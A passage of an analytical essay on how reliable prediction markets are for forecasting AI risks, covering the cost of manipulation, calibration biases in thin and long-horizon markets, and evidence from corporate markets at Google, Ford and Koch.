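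To fully correct a manipulated price, other traders have to be sure that the manipulator had no inside information. A trader who sees the price of a contract on an AI accident jump from 10% to 50% may reasonably suspect that someone inside a company has seen a bad test result. If that suspicion raises the trader's estimate to 30%, they will push the price down only to 30%, or not trade at all.

Small pushes are the harder problem for a market that triggers decisions. Under the earlier rule that stops training when the price passes 10%, moving the price from 9% to 10% costs about 1.1 units. If 9% was correct, the manipulator expects to lose only 0.06 units, and other traders can expect to earn no more than that by undoing the push. For small pushes, the reward for a correction falls roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the push cuts the reward to about a quarter.

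### Who pays for protection

A larger *b* makes it more expensive to push the price and more rewarding to correct it. In these markets, the operator or a sponsor funds the rewards. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the operator's loss as *b* ln(closing price/opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurs. The number of trades in between doesn't affect the loss. If a manipulator pushes the price up and a corrector pushes it back, the operator neither gains nor loses. If nobody corrects it, the manipulator's expected loss of 37 units goes to the operator, but the forecast stays wrong.

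The table shows how these amounts grow with *b*, taking the price before each push as correct.

| *b* | Cost of a push from 10% to 50% | Expected reward for undoing it | Cost of a push from 9% to 10% | Expected reward for undoing it | Sponsor's largest possible loss if the market opens at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 37 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 5,900 | 3,700 | 110 | 6 | 23,000 |
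| 1,000,000 | 590,000 | 370,000 | 11,000 | 570 | 2.3 million |

The sponsor loses the maximum only if traders become certain the event will happen and it then does. If the opening price is accurate, the expected loss is at most about a seventh of that. Even so, a sponsor who risks $2.3 million offers traders only $570 to undo a one-point push across the threshold. Working out whether 9% or 10% is right might take a specialist more than $570 worth of time.

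One drawback of a very large *b*, as Chen and Pennock note, is that the price barely moves even with a large volume of trades. They call the choice of *b* "more art than science". Suppose the market opens at 50% and five people who know that the event will happen spend 50 units each. They move the price to 96% if *b* is 100, but only to 61% if *b* is 1,000 and 51% if it is 10,000. A large *b* therefore limits how far people with little money can move the price, whether or not they are honest. A small market with a large *b* needs informed traders with substantial budgets, or a sponsor who provides the money.

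A better formula can't remove this trade-off. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) describes it as direct, since more liquidity means a higher worst-case loss. But an operator can choose which prices get more liquidity. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a fixed limit on losses, no formula in a broad class gives at least as much liquidity as another at every price. For example, Hanson's rule gives more liquidity near 50% than one alternative does, and less near 0% and 100%. A sponsor who mainly cares about a risk of a few per cent may therefore prefer the alternative.

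### What five traders' price reveals about their beliefs

Even when nobody is manipulating the market and everyone has finished trading, the price in Manski's model only bounds the traders' average belief. The bounds given earlier, *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², come from two extreme cases. At a price *p*, a fraction *p* of the traders believe the event's probability is above *p*. If their estimates are all barely above *p* and everyone else's are zero, the average is *p* × *p*. If they are all certain of the event and everyone else's estimates are just below *p*, the average is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, which equals 2*p* − *p*².

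Wolfers and Zitzewitz supported their reply with data from a free contest in which about 1,320 people stated probabilities for each American football game. Real-money market prices for the same games were generally close to the contestants' average belief. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) also replied that the average belief doesn't matter, arguing that supporters of markets claim only that prices predict well and that Manski hadn't shown a better way of combining what people know. This seems right when there is a long record of prices and outcomes to check. Without one, as with a question about a new AI ability, the case for trusting a price depends more on how the price forms.

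Several of the assumptions on both sides fail with five traders, because each trader can move the price and their beliefs don't form a smooth distribution. Suppose five people with equal budgets put an event's probability at 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 70%, an average of 28%. If they bet everything, as in Manski's model, the price settles at 35%, one person's exact belief. If that person lowers their estimate to 25%, the price falls by ten points, although the average falls by only two. Under the log utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz favoured, the price would equal the average in both cases, but only if all five still ignored their own effect on the price.

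If the five differ in wealth, the richest person's opinion can also dominate, as in the earlier example with three traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought that weighting by wealth could help in the long run, since accurate traders become richer. In a new market with five participants, that hasn't had time to happen.

Even a price that perfectly averaged five people's opinions would be imprecise. If each person's estimate typically misses by 20 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the average of five misses by about nine points and the average of 500 by about one. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík and Rogers, 2017) calls this sampling error and separates it from two other errors in markets with automated market makers: a bias that the market maker introduces, and an error that arises because prices may still be moving when somebody reads them. An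 operator can trade off these two errors, partly through the choice of *b*, but sampling error shrinks only as more traders join.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

For years, most research suggested that manipulation did little harm. In an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some participants had an incentive to distort the price, but this did not make prices less accurate. According to the summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders anticipated the biased offers and discounted them.

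*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. On average they correct for the manipulation, and greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can make prices more accurate, because the money a manipulator loses to better-informed traders gives more people a reason to become informed. This requires that someone can get the relevant information and that the manipulator's losses are large enough to pay for the effort. In a market about a developer's unreleased model, traders might not be able to get the information, and the losses from the small pushes in the table above are too small to pay for the effort.

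The laboratory evidence is also weaker than it once looked. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presented experimental evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) tried to repeat the 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder on whose design the 2006 experiment built. The 1988 study had reported that markets combine scattered information well, but the repeat largely failed to reproduce its main findings. A modified design did work, so small markets may still be able to combine information, but the results suggest that success depends on details of the set-up. This makes it risky to generalise from a laboratory to a real market.

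### 817 markets on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the Manifold experiment mentioned earlier, a much larger test outside the laboratory. Past attempts at manipulation are hard to learn from because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. To get around this problem, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone in each of 817 markets between December 2023 and April 2024.

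Each push cost at most 200 units of Manifold's play money, worth about $2. At the time, users could convert the play money into charitable donations. The markets had at least ten traders each and 27 on average. Many concerned politics, wars or the speed of AI development.

Immediately after the trades, a ten-point gap separated the markets pushed up from those pushed down. Other traders had closed 25% of the gap after a week, 31% after 30 days and 44% after 60 days. So two months after a $2 trade, the average price was still almost three points from where it would have been without the trade. The reversal varied with the type of market.

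| Markets | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders (56 on average) | 37% |
| Same question also on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% |

The difference between markets with many and few traders narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), while the difference for recent trading met it (*p* = 0.041). Nobody assigned these features at random, so they may not have caused the differences, but the pattern fits the theory. An outside estimate, such as Metaculus's, helps people tell a mistaken price from new information. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, traders who adopted the market price as their own belief never reversed a push to the price.

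Part of the explanation may be that correcting these prices wasn't worth anyone's time. In a market at 50% where the push cost the full $2, Manifold's pricing formula implies that someone who knew the push was random could expect to earn about 10 cents by reversing it. Most people would want much more than that just to read the question.

A smaller follow-up used 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, so the reward for correcting it was larger, about 60 cents by the same calculation. Prices seemed to revert faster, but the sample was too small to be sure, and the effect of their trades was still visible on each of the six days for which they had complete data.

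Rasooly and Rozzi argue that their results probably understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they traded only once in each market. But they also chose pushes small enough to look plausible. They expect very large pushes to be less persuasive, so a jump from 10% to 50% may well disappear sooner than a rise from 9% to 12%. We also can't tell from the experiment how a market with millions of dollars at stake would respond. Under their model, a push of a given size might last even longer there, since undoing it would take more money.

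### Who does the correcting

Even without manipulation, a price can stay wrong if the people who know better don't trade. *Crowds Believe in You* examined 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own goals, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The median market had nine traders besides the person whose goal it was. Final prices were too high by 4.4 percentage points on average, and the orders that moved prices towards the truth came late. The person with the goal accounted for 38% of that movement, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events.

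A market about an unreleased AI model is similar in that a few employees know the test results and everyone else is guessing. If those employees aren't allowed to trade, or don't want to reveal what they know, adding outsiders won't make the price much more accurate.

Traders can also cheat by changing the result on which a contract pays, without manipulating the contract's price. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. After its launch, net orders on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. In the periods with the most suspicious trading, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. The problem largely disappeared once Polymarket settled the contract on an average price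 over 60 seconds. A contract on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold could have the same weakness if it pays according to a single test score or one official's announcement, which traders might be able to influence.

The mere possibility of manipulation can make a price less useful. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who suspected manipulation made worse decisions even when there were no manipulators.

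### When winners can't enjoy the payout

Everything so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens. Wolfers and Zitzewitz state the condition in their model that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market. This is nearly true for a football game but false for a catastrophe. Hanson noted that, in general, one can't separate what people believe about an event from how much they value money if it happens, unless one makes further assumptions.

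Suppose a trader thinks a catastrophe has probability *p*, and that a dollar afterwards would be worth *k* times as much to them as a dollar in a world without it. Buying a contract at price *c* gains them 1 − *c* if the catastrophe happens and loses them *c* if it doesn't. They break even when *pk*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*c*, so the most they will pay is

*c* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

For someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 10%, the formula gives these prices.

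| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe (*k*) | Example | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trader survives but loses most of their savings | 25 cents |
| 1 | The trader's life barely changes | 10 cents |
| 0.1 | There is little left to buy, or the platform probably can't pay | 1.1 cents |
| 0 | Nobody survives | 0 cents |

The price can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the risk. People may overpay for a contract on a disaster they expect to survive, because it works like insurance, and they will underpay if the money is likely to be useless. An observer who sees a price of 5 cents and doesn't know *k* can't tell whether traders think the risk is about 2% (if *k* is 3) or about 34% (if *k* is 0.1).

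The price of a contract that pays out if humans go extinct carries no information about the risk. A trader who believes the chance is 30% still does best by selling at any price above zero, since they keep the money in every future where they are alive to spend it. Somebody might buy hoping to resell at a higher price, but that works only while there are later buyers with the same hope. An automated market maker will always quote a price, but traders will push it towards zero whatever they believe.

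Chen and Pennock use human extinction as an example of an outcome that nobody can measure afterwards. For such questions they describe peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Under certain conditions, honesty is each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest too. These methods may draw out what the participants believe, but they don't protect against a mistake that all of them share.

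A more practical option is a contract on a smaller event that traders would survive, such as an AI accident costing more than $1 billion within the next year. The winners could spend their money, and the outcome would show whether the price had been reasonable. Somebody would still have to judge how well the chance of such an accident predicts the chance of a far worse one, and no market could pay them for getting that right.

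## How accurate are public markets with little trading?

In the last days before a question closes, public markets with modest trading have been almost as well calibrated as busy ones. Months before closing, most markets price unlikely events too high, and limited evidence suggests that thinly traded markets do worst. Researchers usually drop the thinnest markets from their data, so nobody knows much about the accuracy of a market with four traders.

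### One-day bets on TradeSports

More liquidity ought to make prices more accurate, because people with good information can bet more before the price moves against them. Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, tested this on TradeSports, an online exchange for bets on sport and financial markets. A program recorded the state of each market about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock used only one-day contracts, such as bets on whether the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points up, and measured liquidity by the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the amount on offer near the current price, and the volume traded so far.

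Liquid contracts were no better calibrated than illiquid ones. Both tended to have a favourite–longshot bias, with prices too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The bias averaged about two percentage points across sport and finance. It was five or six points in financial contracts with the narrowest gap between buy and sell offers, which is usually a sign of a healthy market.

Liquid prices were also less informative about the outcome, because they stayed closer to 50%. To check that liquidity was the cause, Tetlock looked at changes in liquidity caused by unrelated events. For example, a busy day in baseball can bring more people to the exchange without affecting the Dow. In four of six such tests, extra liquidity made prices significantly less informative. A financial contract priced at 75 cents with a two-cent gap between buy and sell offers would typically have been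 priced at 83 cents with a four-cent gap.

Tetlock's explanation is that many people who leave standing offers don't consider who will accept them. Suppose a contract on a team to win is trading at 60 cents, with $5,000 of offers to sell near that price, when the team scores. Anyone watching the game can buy at 60 cents, and the price won't rise far until they have bought most of the $5,000. With only $200 on offer, it would jump almost at once. Hanson expected careful traders to withhold offers for this reason, but plenty of people on TradeSports left them up, and the offers accepted while news was coming in lost money on average. People who left standing offers also tended to buy cheap contracts and sell expensive ones, which helped sustain the favourite–longshot bias.

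This is a good reason not to treat volume as proof of accuracy, but it does little to justify trusting a thin market. Tetlock excluded markets with less than $100 traded, less than $100 on offer or a gap of more than ten points between buying and selling prices, so he compared moderately traded markets with heavily traded ones. The explanation also depends on news arriving quickly while many old offers are still open, which seems unlikely in a little-traded market on an AI question.

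### The last ten days on Kalshi

Kalshi's data allow a similar comparison across many more subjects. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices on 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025, counting both sides of each trade. They took each contract's closing price and its earlier prices at one-day intervals, for up to ten days before closing. Events with higher prices happened more often, and the average error fell every day as closing approached, most steeply on the last day.

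There was a clear favourite–longshot bias here too. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The percentage losses look large because the prices are low. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40%, although the price is off by only two percentage points. That error still matters to someone using the price to estimate a rare risk, because it overstates the risk by two-thirds.

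The bias was slightly worse in the least-traded fifth of contracts than in the rest. The lines that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to closing prices imply that a contract priced at 5 cents had about a 2.8% chance of paying out in that fifth and a 3.5% chance in the most-traded fifth. Above the lowest fifth, they found no evidence that prices in busier markets were better predictors, despite large differences in volume. Average volume was $1,199 in the least-traded tenth of contracts and $526,245 in the most-traded tenth.

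They attribute the bias to modest disagreement among traders, combined with a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. Tetlock attributes it to naive standing offers, but on Kalshi the people who posted offers did better than those who accepted them, losing about 10% on an average contract rather than 31%. However, the Kalshi study didn't separate out the moments when news arrived, so both explanations could be partly right.

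Bürgi and colleagues, like Tetlock, left out the thinnest markets. They included only contracts with at least $1,000 of trading and a final gap of no more than 20 cents between buy and sell offers. Their results make it reasonable to take a closing price seriously after only a few thousand dollars of trading. The results don't cover a market with $300 of trading, or any price from six months before the outcome.

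### What the platforms' own figures can show

Polymarket's own figures seem to contradict these studies. Its accuracy page has shown Brier scores improving steadily with volume, from 0.09 in the smallest markets to 0.02 in the largest.

| Volume | Reported Brier score | Price at which a perfectly calibrated market would expect this score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 0.09 | 90% |
| $10,000 to $25,000 | 0.08 | 91% |
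| $25,000 to $100,000 | 0.07 | 92% |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 0.03 | 97% |
| Over $1 million | 0.02 | 98% |

The last column shows why such figures can mislead. If a price *p* is exactly right, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), so nearly settled questions get better scores than uncertain ones even when every price is correct. The whole improvement in the table could occur with perfect calibration if the typical favourite stood at 90% in small markets and 98% in large ones. Large markets may attract easier questions, or their prices may date from when people almost knew the answer. Volume may also help, but measuring how much would require comparing markets on similar questions, at similar prices and with similar time left before the outcome.

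Manifold's statistics show that accuracy peaks at around 10 to 20 traders. Manifold also claims that 16 traders are enough, citing Jed Christiansen's *Prediction Markets* (2007). Christiansen ran a series of small markets in the summer of 2006 and found them very well calibrated, including for small probabilities, although traders received no incentives.

The 16-trader threshold is better treated as tentative evidence than as a rule. Christiansen called it a "potential" minimum, and over half of the traders in these markets rarely traded. If the same is true elsewhere, a market with 16 listed traders may reflect the views of seven or eight people. The threshold also concerns calibration, and a market can be well calibrated without distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

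### Prices months before the outcome

The time left until the outcome seems to matter more than volume. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, analysed 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Nearly all of them ran for a month or longer. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. This bias was stronger with more than 100 days to go, and also in politics, where events priced at 20 cents happened 10.9% of the time and those priced at 80 cents happened 92.8% of the time.

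Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale, with 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and time horizon, Le fitted the equation

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the price and *q* the actual chance of the event. A slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The average slope on Kalshi rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Le corrects a price with the formula *p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*), which leaves out the constant *a*. With Le's slopes for Kalshi, a price of 20 cents corresponds to the following chances.

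| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | More than a month before closing |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11% | 8% |
| Sport | 19% | 8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 20% | 13% |
| Finance | 20% | 16% |
| Weather | 22% | 13% |
| Entertainment | 23% | 21% |

A day before a market closes, its price needs little correction except in politics. More than a month before closing, the price is too high in every subject except entertainment, and in politics and sport it is more than double the actual chance.

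More trading doesn't remove this bias, which was still there when Le looked only at high-volume markets. Polymarket had about nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, but its political prices were still clearly compressed towards 50%, though less than Kalshi's, with an average slope of 1.31 compared with 1.64. Le suggests that large bets by committed supporters of each side cancel out and hold the price near the middle. On Kalshi, large political trades did take place at more compressed prices than small ones, but on Polymarket there was no significant difference.

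The number of trades makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many trades depend on the same outcome. Thousands of people may trade the same contract, and one election can settle dozens of contracts. When Le accounted for trades sharing a contract by resampling whole markets instead of single trades, the margin of error on the trade-size effect grew about two and a half times. The slopes for politics more than a month ahead may depend largely on a handful of elections.

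The most direct evidence on thin markets with distant outcomes is an undergraduate thesis submitted in December 2025, *Trading Volume and Forecast Accuracy in Kalshi Prediction Markets* (Smole, 2026). Smole found that Kalshi's markets were typically well calibrated near the end, but that low-volume markets were substantially worse than others at longer horizons. With the same time left, prices were more accurate when more trading had already taken place. However, they were less accurate in markets that ended with higher total volume.

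The reversal probably occurs because surprises attract traders. If a contract on a company's collapse stands at 5 cents and nothing happens, few people look at it. If the company does collapse, thousands start trading, and the market ends up with a large total volume and an early price that was badly wrong. This could help explain why Page and Clemen, who used each market's final total, found no significant effect of volume. It doesn't affect the volume comparison by Bürgi and colleagues, because the two measures are the same at closing.

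### Money tied up for years

Traders have to commit money until the outcome is known, and Page and Clemen think that traders' dislike of this causes much of the long-range bias. In their model, a payout at the end is worth only 1/*β* as much as the same sum today, where *β* is above 1 and grows with the wait. A trader who puts the chance at *q* buys at price *p* if *q* is above *βp*, bets against the event if *q* is below 1 − *β*(1 − *p*), and otherwise stays out.

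If *β* = 1.1 and the price is 80 cents, buyers need a belief above 88%, eight points over the price, while people betting against the event need one below 78%, only two points under it. Waiting deters buyers more because they have to put up 80 cents rather than 20. With fewer buyers, the price falls towards 50 cents. At low prices, waiting deters people betting against the event more, so the price rises towards 50 cents.

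The effect is severe for unlikely events. At a price of 5 cents, a bet against the event costs 95 cents and returns at most a dollar, a gain of about 5%. Someone who could earn 10% elsewhere in the meantime won't make that bet, even if they are certain the event won't happen. In general, betting against an event is never worthwhile at prices below 1 − 1/*β*. The table gives this minimum price for a market that pays no interest.

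| Time until the outcome | Floor if money could earn 4% a year elsewhere | Floor if money could earn 10% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| 2 years | 8 cents | 17 cents |
| 5 years | 18 cents | 38 cents |
| 10 years | 32 cents | 61 cents |

If an automated market maker opens a ten-year contract on an AI disaster at 30 cents, a trader who thinks the disaster is impossible has no reason to correct the price unless they expect to sell their position early at a profit.

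Page and Clemen saw real prices fall below these floors, with trades under 5 cents in markets that had a year or more to run. Prices very close to zero or one dollar also looked well calibrated, which their model can't explain. They suspected that the people still trading at those prices were gambling for fun or trying to influence the price. The model therefore explains the bias at 20 or 80 cents better than it explains trading at 1 cent.

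A price can be higher than the typical trader's estimate even when nobody minds waiting for the payout. In Manski's model, which assumes nobody does, only a fifth of traders put the chance above 20% when the price is 20 cents.

An obvious remedy is to pay interest on money tied up in contracts. Intrade did this for balances above $20,000, and the bias remained. Kalshi introduced interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for a proper test on markets that run for years. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated 400 markets, each with ten AI models as traders. Each market's event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw 200 random draws made with that probability. Markets resolved after either four days or two years, with or without interest. Traders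 could also put their money into a safe or a risky investment instead.

Without interest, the longer wait raised the average error of the final price from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points and cut the share of wealth that traders held in contracts from 75% to 17%. Interest removed about 83% of the extra error and raised that share to 62%, but the gap between buying and selling offers stayed wide.

Maresca's extra error of 0.7 points is far below the roughly six points that theory predicted, and Maresca suggests that earlier work overstated the problem, partly because distant events are more uncertain. That is only half convincing, because uncertainty should make forecasts less extreme but shouldn't by itself make events priced at 20 cents happen only 15% of the time. The simulated traders also had unusually good information. Two hundred draws are enough to estimate a 5% chance to within about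 one and a half points, so the traders had little to disagree about, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI disaster.

The result for participation may matter more, because prices are harder to move in a market with more money in it. But interest helps less the further it falls below what traders could earn elsewhere. If a platform pays 3.25% a year, roughly Kalshi's rate at the time of Maresca's study, the ten-year floor drops from 32 cents to about 7 for someone who could earn 4%. For someone who expects 10% from shares, it drops only from 61 cents to about 47.

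### Goals people set for themselves

Manifold's markets about users' own goals tend to be priced too high, a bias that has little to do with waiting. *Crowds Believe in You*, the October 2026 study, found that final prices were 4.4 points too high across 6,150 such markets by 1,660 people, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Among personal-goal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the overestimate was 9.4 points, and a price of 50% corresponded to a chance of about 39%.

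Psychologists have long known that people are too optimistic about their own plans. Observers are usually more realistic in laboratory studies, but they weren't on Manifold. In the first day of trading, observers lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points. The overestimate appeared even when the person with the goal never traded, but not in the 294 markets on outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. More observers helped somewhat, as the difference from outside events fell from 3.5 points overall to 2.3 points in markets with at least 15 observers.

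Prices were less accurate for personal goals (Brier score 0.105) than for outside events (0.049), mainly because they separated successes from failures less well. Optimism contributed less. Worse calibration accounted for only 0.003 of the difference, so a correction learned from earlier markets improved later scores by only 1.5%.

A market on whether an AI developer will meet a safety commitment might also be too optimistic. Suppose a contract pays out if a company has a promised security standard in place by June. Outsiders can read the company's plan but can't see its progress, and the employees who can see it may not be allowed to trade. If the bias were as large as on Manifold, a price of 50 cents would imply about a 39% chance that the company meets the deadline.

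This is an inference, since the study covered individuals using play money. A company has more to lose by missing a public deadline, and traders may be less charitable to it than to a stranger trying to go to the gym. A company might also declare a vague commitment met, which would make the contract pay out more often without improving safety. It would still be sensible to check the price against how often developers have kept similar promises, because Manifold's observers seem to have neglected that comparison.

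### Applying these results to AI risk

The long-range bias is the finding most likely to carry over to markets on AI accidents, though its size will probably differ. A contract on a serious AI accident several years away would tie up money for longer than almost any contract in these studies, and its traders may disagree as firmly as political partisans do. Using Le's slopes for markets more than a month from closing, a price of 10 cents would imply a probability of about 2% if these markets behaved like those on politics and 11% if they behaved like those on entertainment. There is little basis for choosing a correction, because Le's comparison between the two platforms left out 42.5% of Polymarket's markets as "Other", a group that included technology launches. The price could also be too low for a catastrophe that would make the winnings worthless.

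Rare risks are hard to read from prices. In the Kalshi data, contracts traded in whole cents from 1 to 99, so a price couldn't show whether a risk was 0.1% or 1%. Le excluded prices below 5 cents. Christiansen's good results for small probabilities came from markets that ran for a single summer, so they don't show that traders can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk five years ahead.

The findings on liquidity are the least applicable to questions about AI disasters. Page and Clemen found no significant effect of volume in markets that ran for months, but they used final volume totals, which may have hidden an effect. Both Tetlock and Bürgi and colleagues compared busy and quiet markets using prices from the last day or so before the outcome. Those markets covered subjects such as sport, share prices and the weather, where traders learn quickly whether they were right. Traders get almost no such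 feedback on AI disasters. It would take about 300 independent questions to tell whether events priced at 5 cents happen 5% of the time or only half as often, but a single advance in AI could change the answers to many of the questions at once.

Developers or regulators could get closer to the conditions in which these markets have done well by repeatedly asking short-term questions, such as whether any major developer will report a serious security breach in the next three months. Even then, prices are most accurate just before the outcome, when there may be too little time to build a safeguard.

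## How accurate are prediction markets inside organisations?

Markets inside companies have usually forecast sales and economic figures somewhat better than the companies' own experts, even with few traders and very small prizes. They were less accurate at predicting whether colleagues would finish projects on time, because employees were too optimistic. Most companies soon stopped using their markets, and senior managers closed or restricted some of them when prices pointed to trouble with a project.

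### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The most detailed evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which covers Google, Ford and an anonymous basic-materials conglomerate called Firm X. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) identified Firm X as Koch Industries in an earlier draft. Cowgill helped create Google's markets as an employee there, several years before becoming an economist.

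| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| Active traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per market | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
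| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly sales, new car features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |

Counting traders overstates how crowded Google's markets were. One employee wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades, according to *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets.

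Koch's markets were by far the thinnest of the three, yet their prices were the best calibrated and showed almost no bias from the beginning. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point to experience as one reason, since the average Koch trader made 220 trades, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. The choice of questions probably helped too, because nearly all concerned events outside the company and most had an answer within a month.

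Koch also used an automated market maker, which needs an opening price, and the organisers chose it carefully. After only a few trades, a price may still be close to where they set it. Part of Koch's good record may therefore be due to the people who designed the contracts, and a thin market with a carelessly chosen opening price might do much worse.

### How much better than the experts?

Ford needs weekly sales forecasts to plan production, and it already employed experts to make them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the experts' official forecasts for six vehicle models with the market's forecasts from just before the experts issued theirs.

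Google and Koch had no official forecasts for the subjects of their markets. At Google, however, an expert such as the Gmail product manager divided the possible numbers of users into ranges that seemed equally likely. Koch's experts did the same for some economic figures. For others, they chose a single threshold that the figure seemed equally likely to be above or below. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated these choices as expert forecasts and compared them with prices from the first 24 hours of trading.

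| Comparison | How much lower the market's mean squared error was | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Koch, economic figures divided into ranges | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures with one threshold | 9% | 0.002 |

Cowgill and Zitzewitz summarise these results as an improvement of up to 25% in mean squared error. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error falls by a smaller percentage. With a 25% improvement, a sales forecast that typically missed by 1,000 vehicles would miss by about 870.

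Ford provides the fairest comparison, because its experts' forecasts mattered to the company and most traders couldn't see them. But the Ford data cover only 13 weeks, and if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The results for Google and Koch are much less likely to be due to chance. However, their experts may have put less effort into choosing ranges than Ford's put into forecasting sales. Traders at Google and Koch could also see the experts' choices before adding what they knew.

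The Ford data also show why a company shouldn't simply replace its experts with a market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38. The experts' forecast therefore contained useful information that the market price lacked.

### Measuring optimism at Google

If prices are accurate, nothing that people know at the time of a trade should predict whether the buyer will gain or lose. Cowgill and Zitzewitz therefore looked for biases by testing whether features of a contract predicted its final payout minus the price paid. To measure optimism, they scored each possible outcome from +1 (best for the company) to −1 (worst).

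At Google, contracts on the best outcome were overpriced by about 10 percentage points relative to contracts on a neutral one. The bias depended heavily on the topic.

| Subject of Google's markets | How overpriced the best outcome was |
|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 24 points |
| Product quality | 9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Demand for products | 4 points (not statistically significant) |
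| Outside news | −11 points (underpriced) |

In markets with two possible outcomes, Cowgill and colleagues found that the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but happened only about 20% of the time when each market was weighted by its number of trades.

Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the optimistic bias was largest. It therefore seems unlikely that the forecasts were reasonable and only look optimistic because the company had a disappointing few years.

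The same method revealed smaller biases. People at Google seemed to prefer buying to selling, which left contracts slightly overpriced overall. Favourites were also overpriced, by about two points for every 10 points their price was above an equal share among the possible answers. This is the reverse of the favourite–longshot bias found on most public markets, so a correction based on Kalshi data could make prices inside a company less accurate.

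Ford's markets on car features did worst. Employees predicted whether a focus group would like ideas such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. The focus groups almost never liked features that divided employees, even when the price was near 50%. This was called optimism in the 2013 draft, but the only optimism bias mentioned in the published abstract is at Google. Traders at Ford could express optimism only by buying, so a general preference for buying would have produced the same results.

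New employees at Google were more likely than others to bet on good outcomes. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they may not yet have learned that the company's deadlines were often goals rather than forecasts. People working on a project and their friends also tended to bet on its success, and together they made about 10% of trades.

The optimism bias was also about four points larger than usual the day after Google's shares rose by 2%. The effect disappeared a day later, which suggests that it came from people's good mood rather than from real news about their projects.

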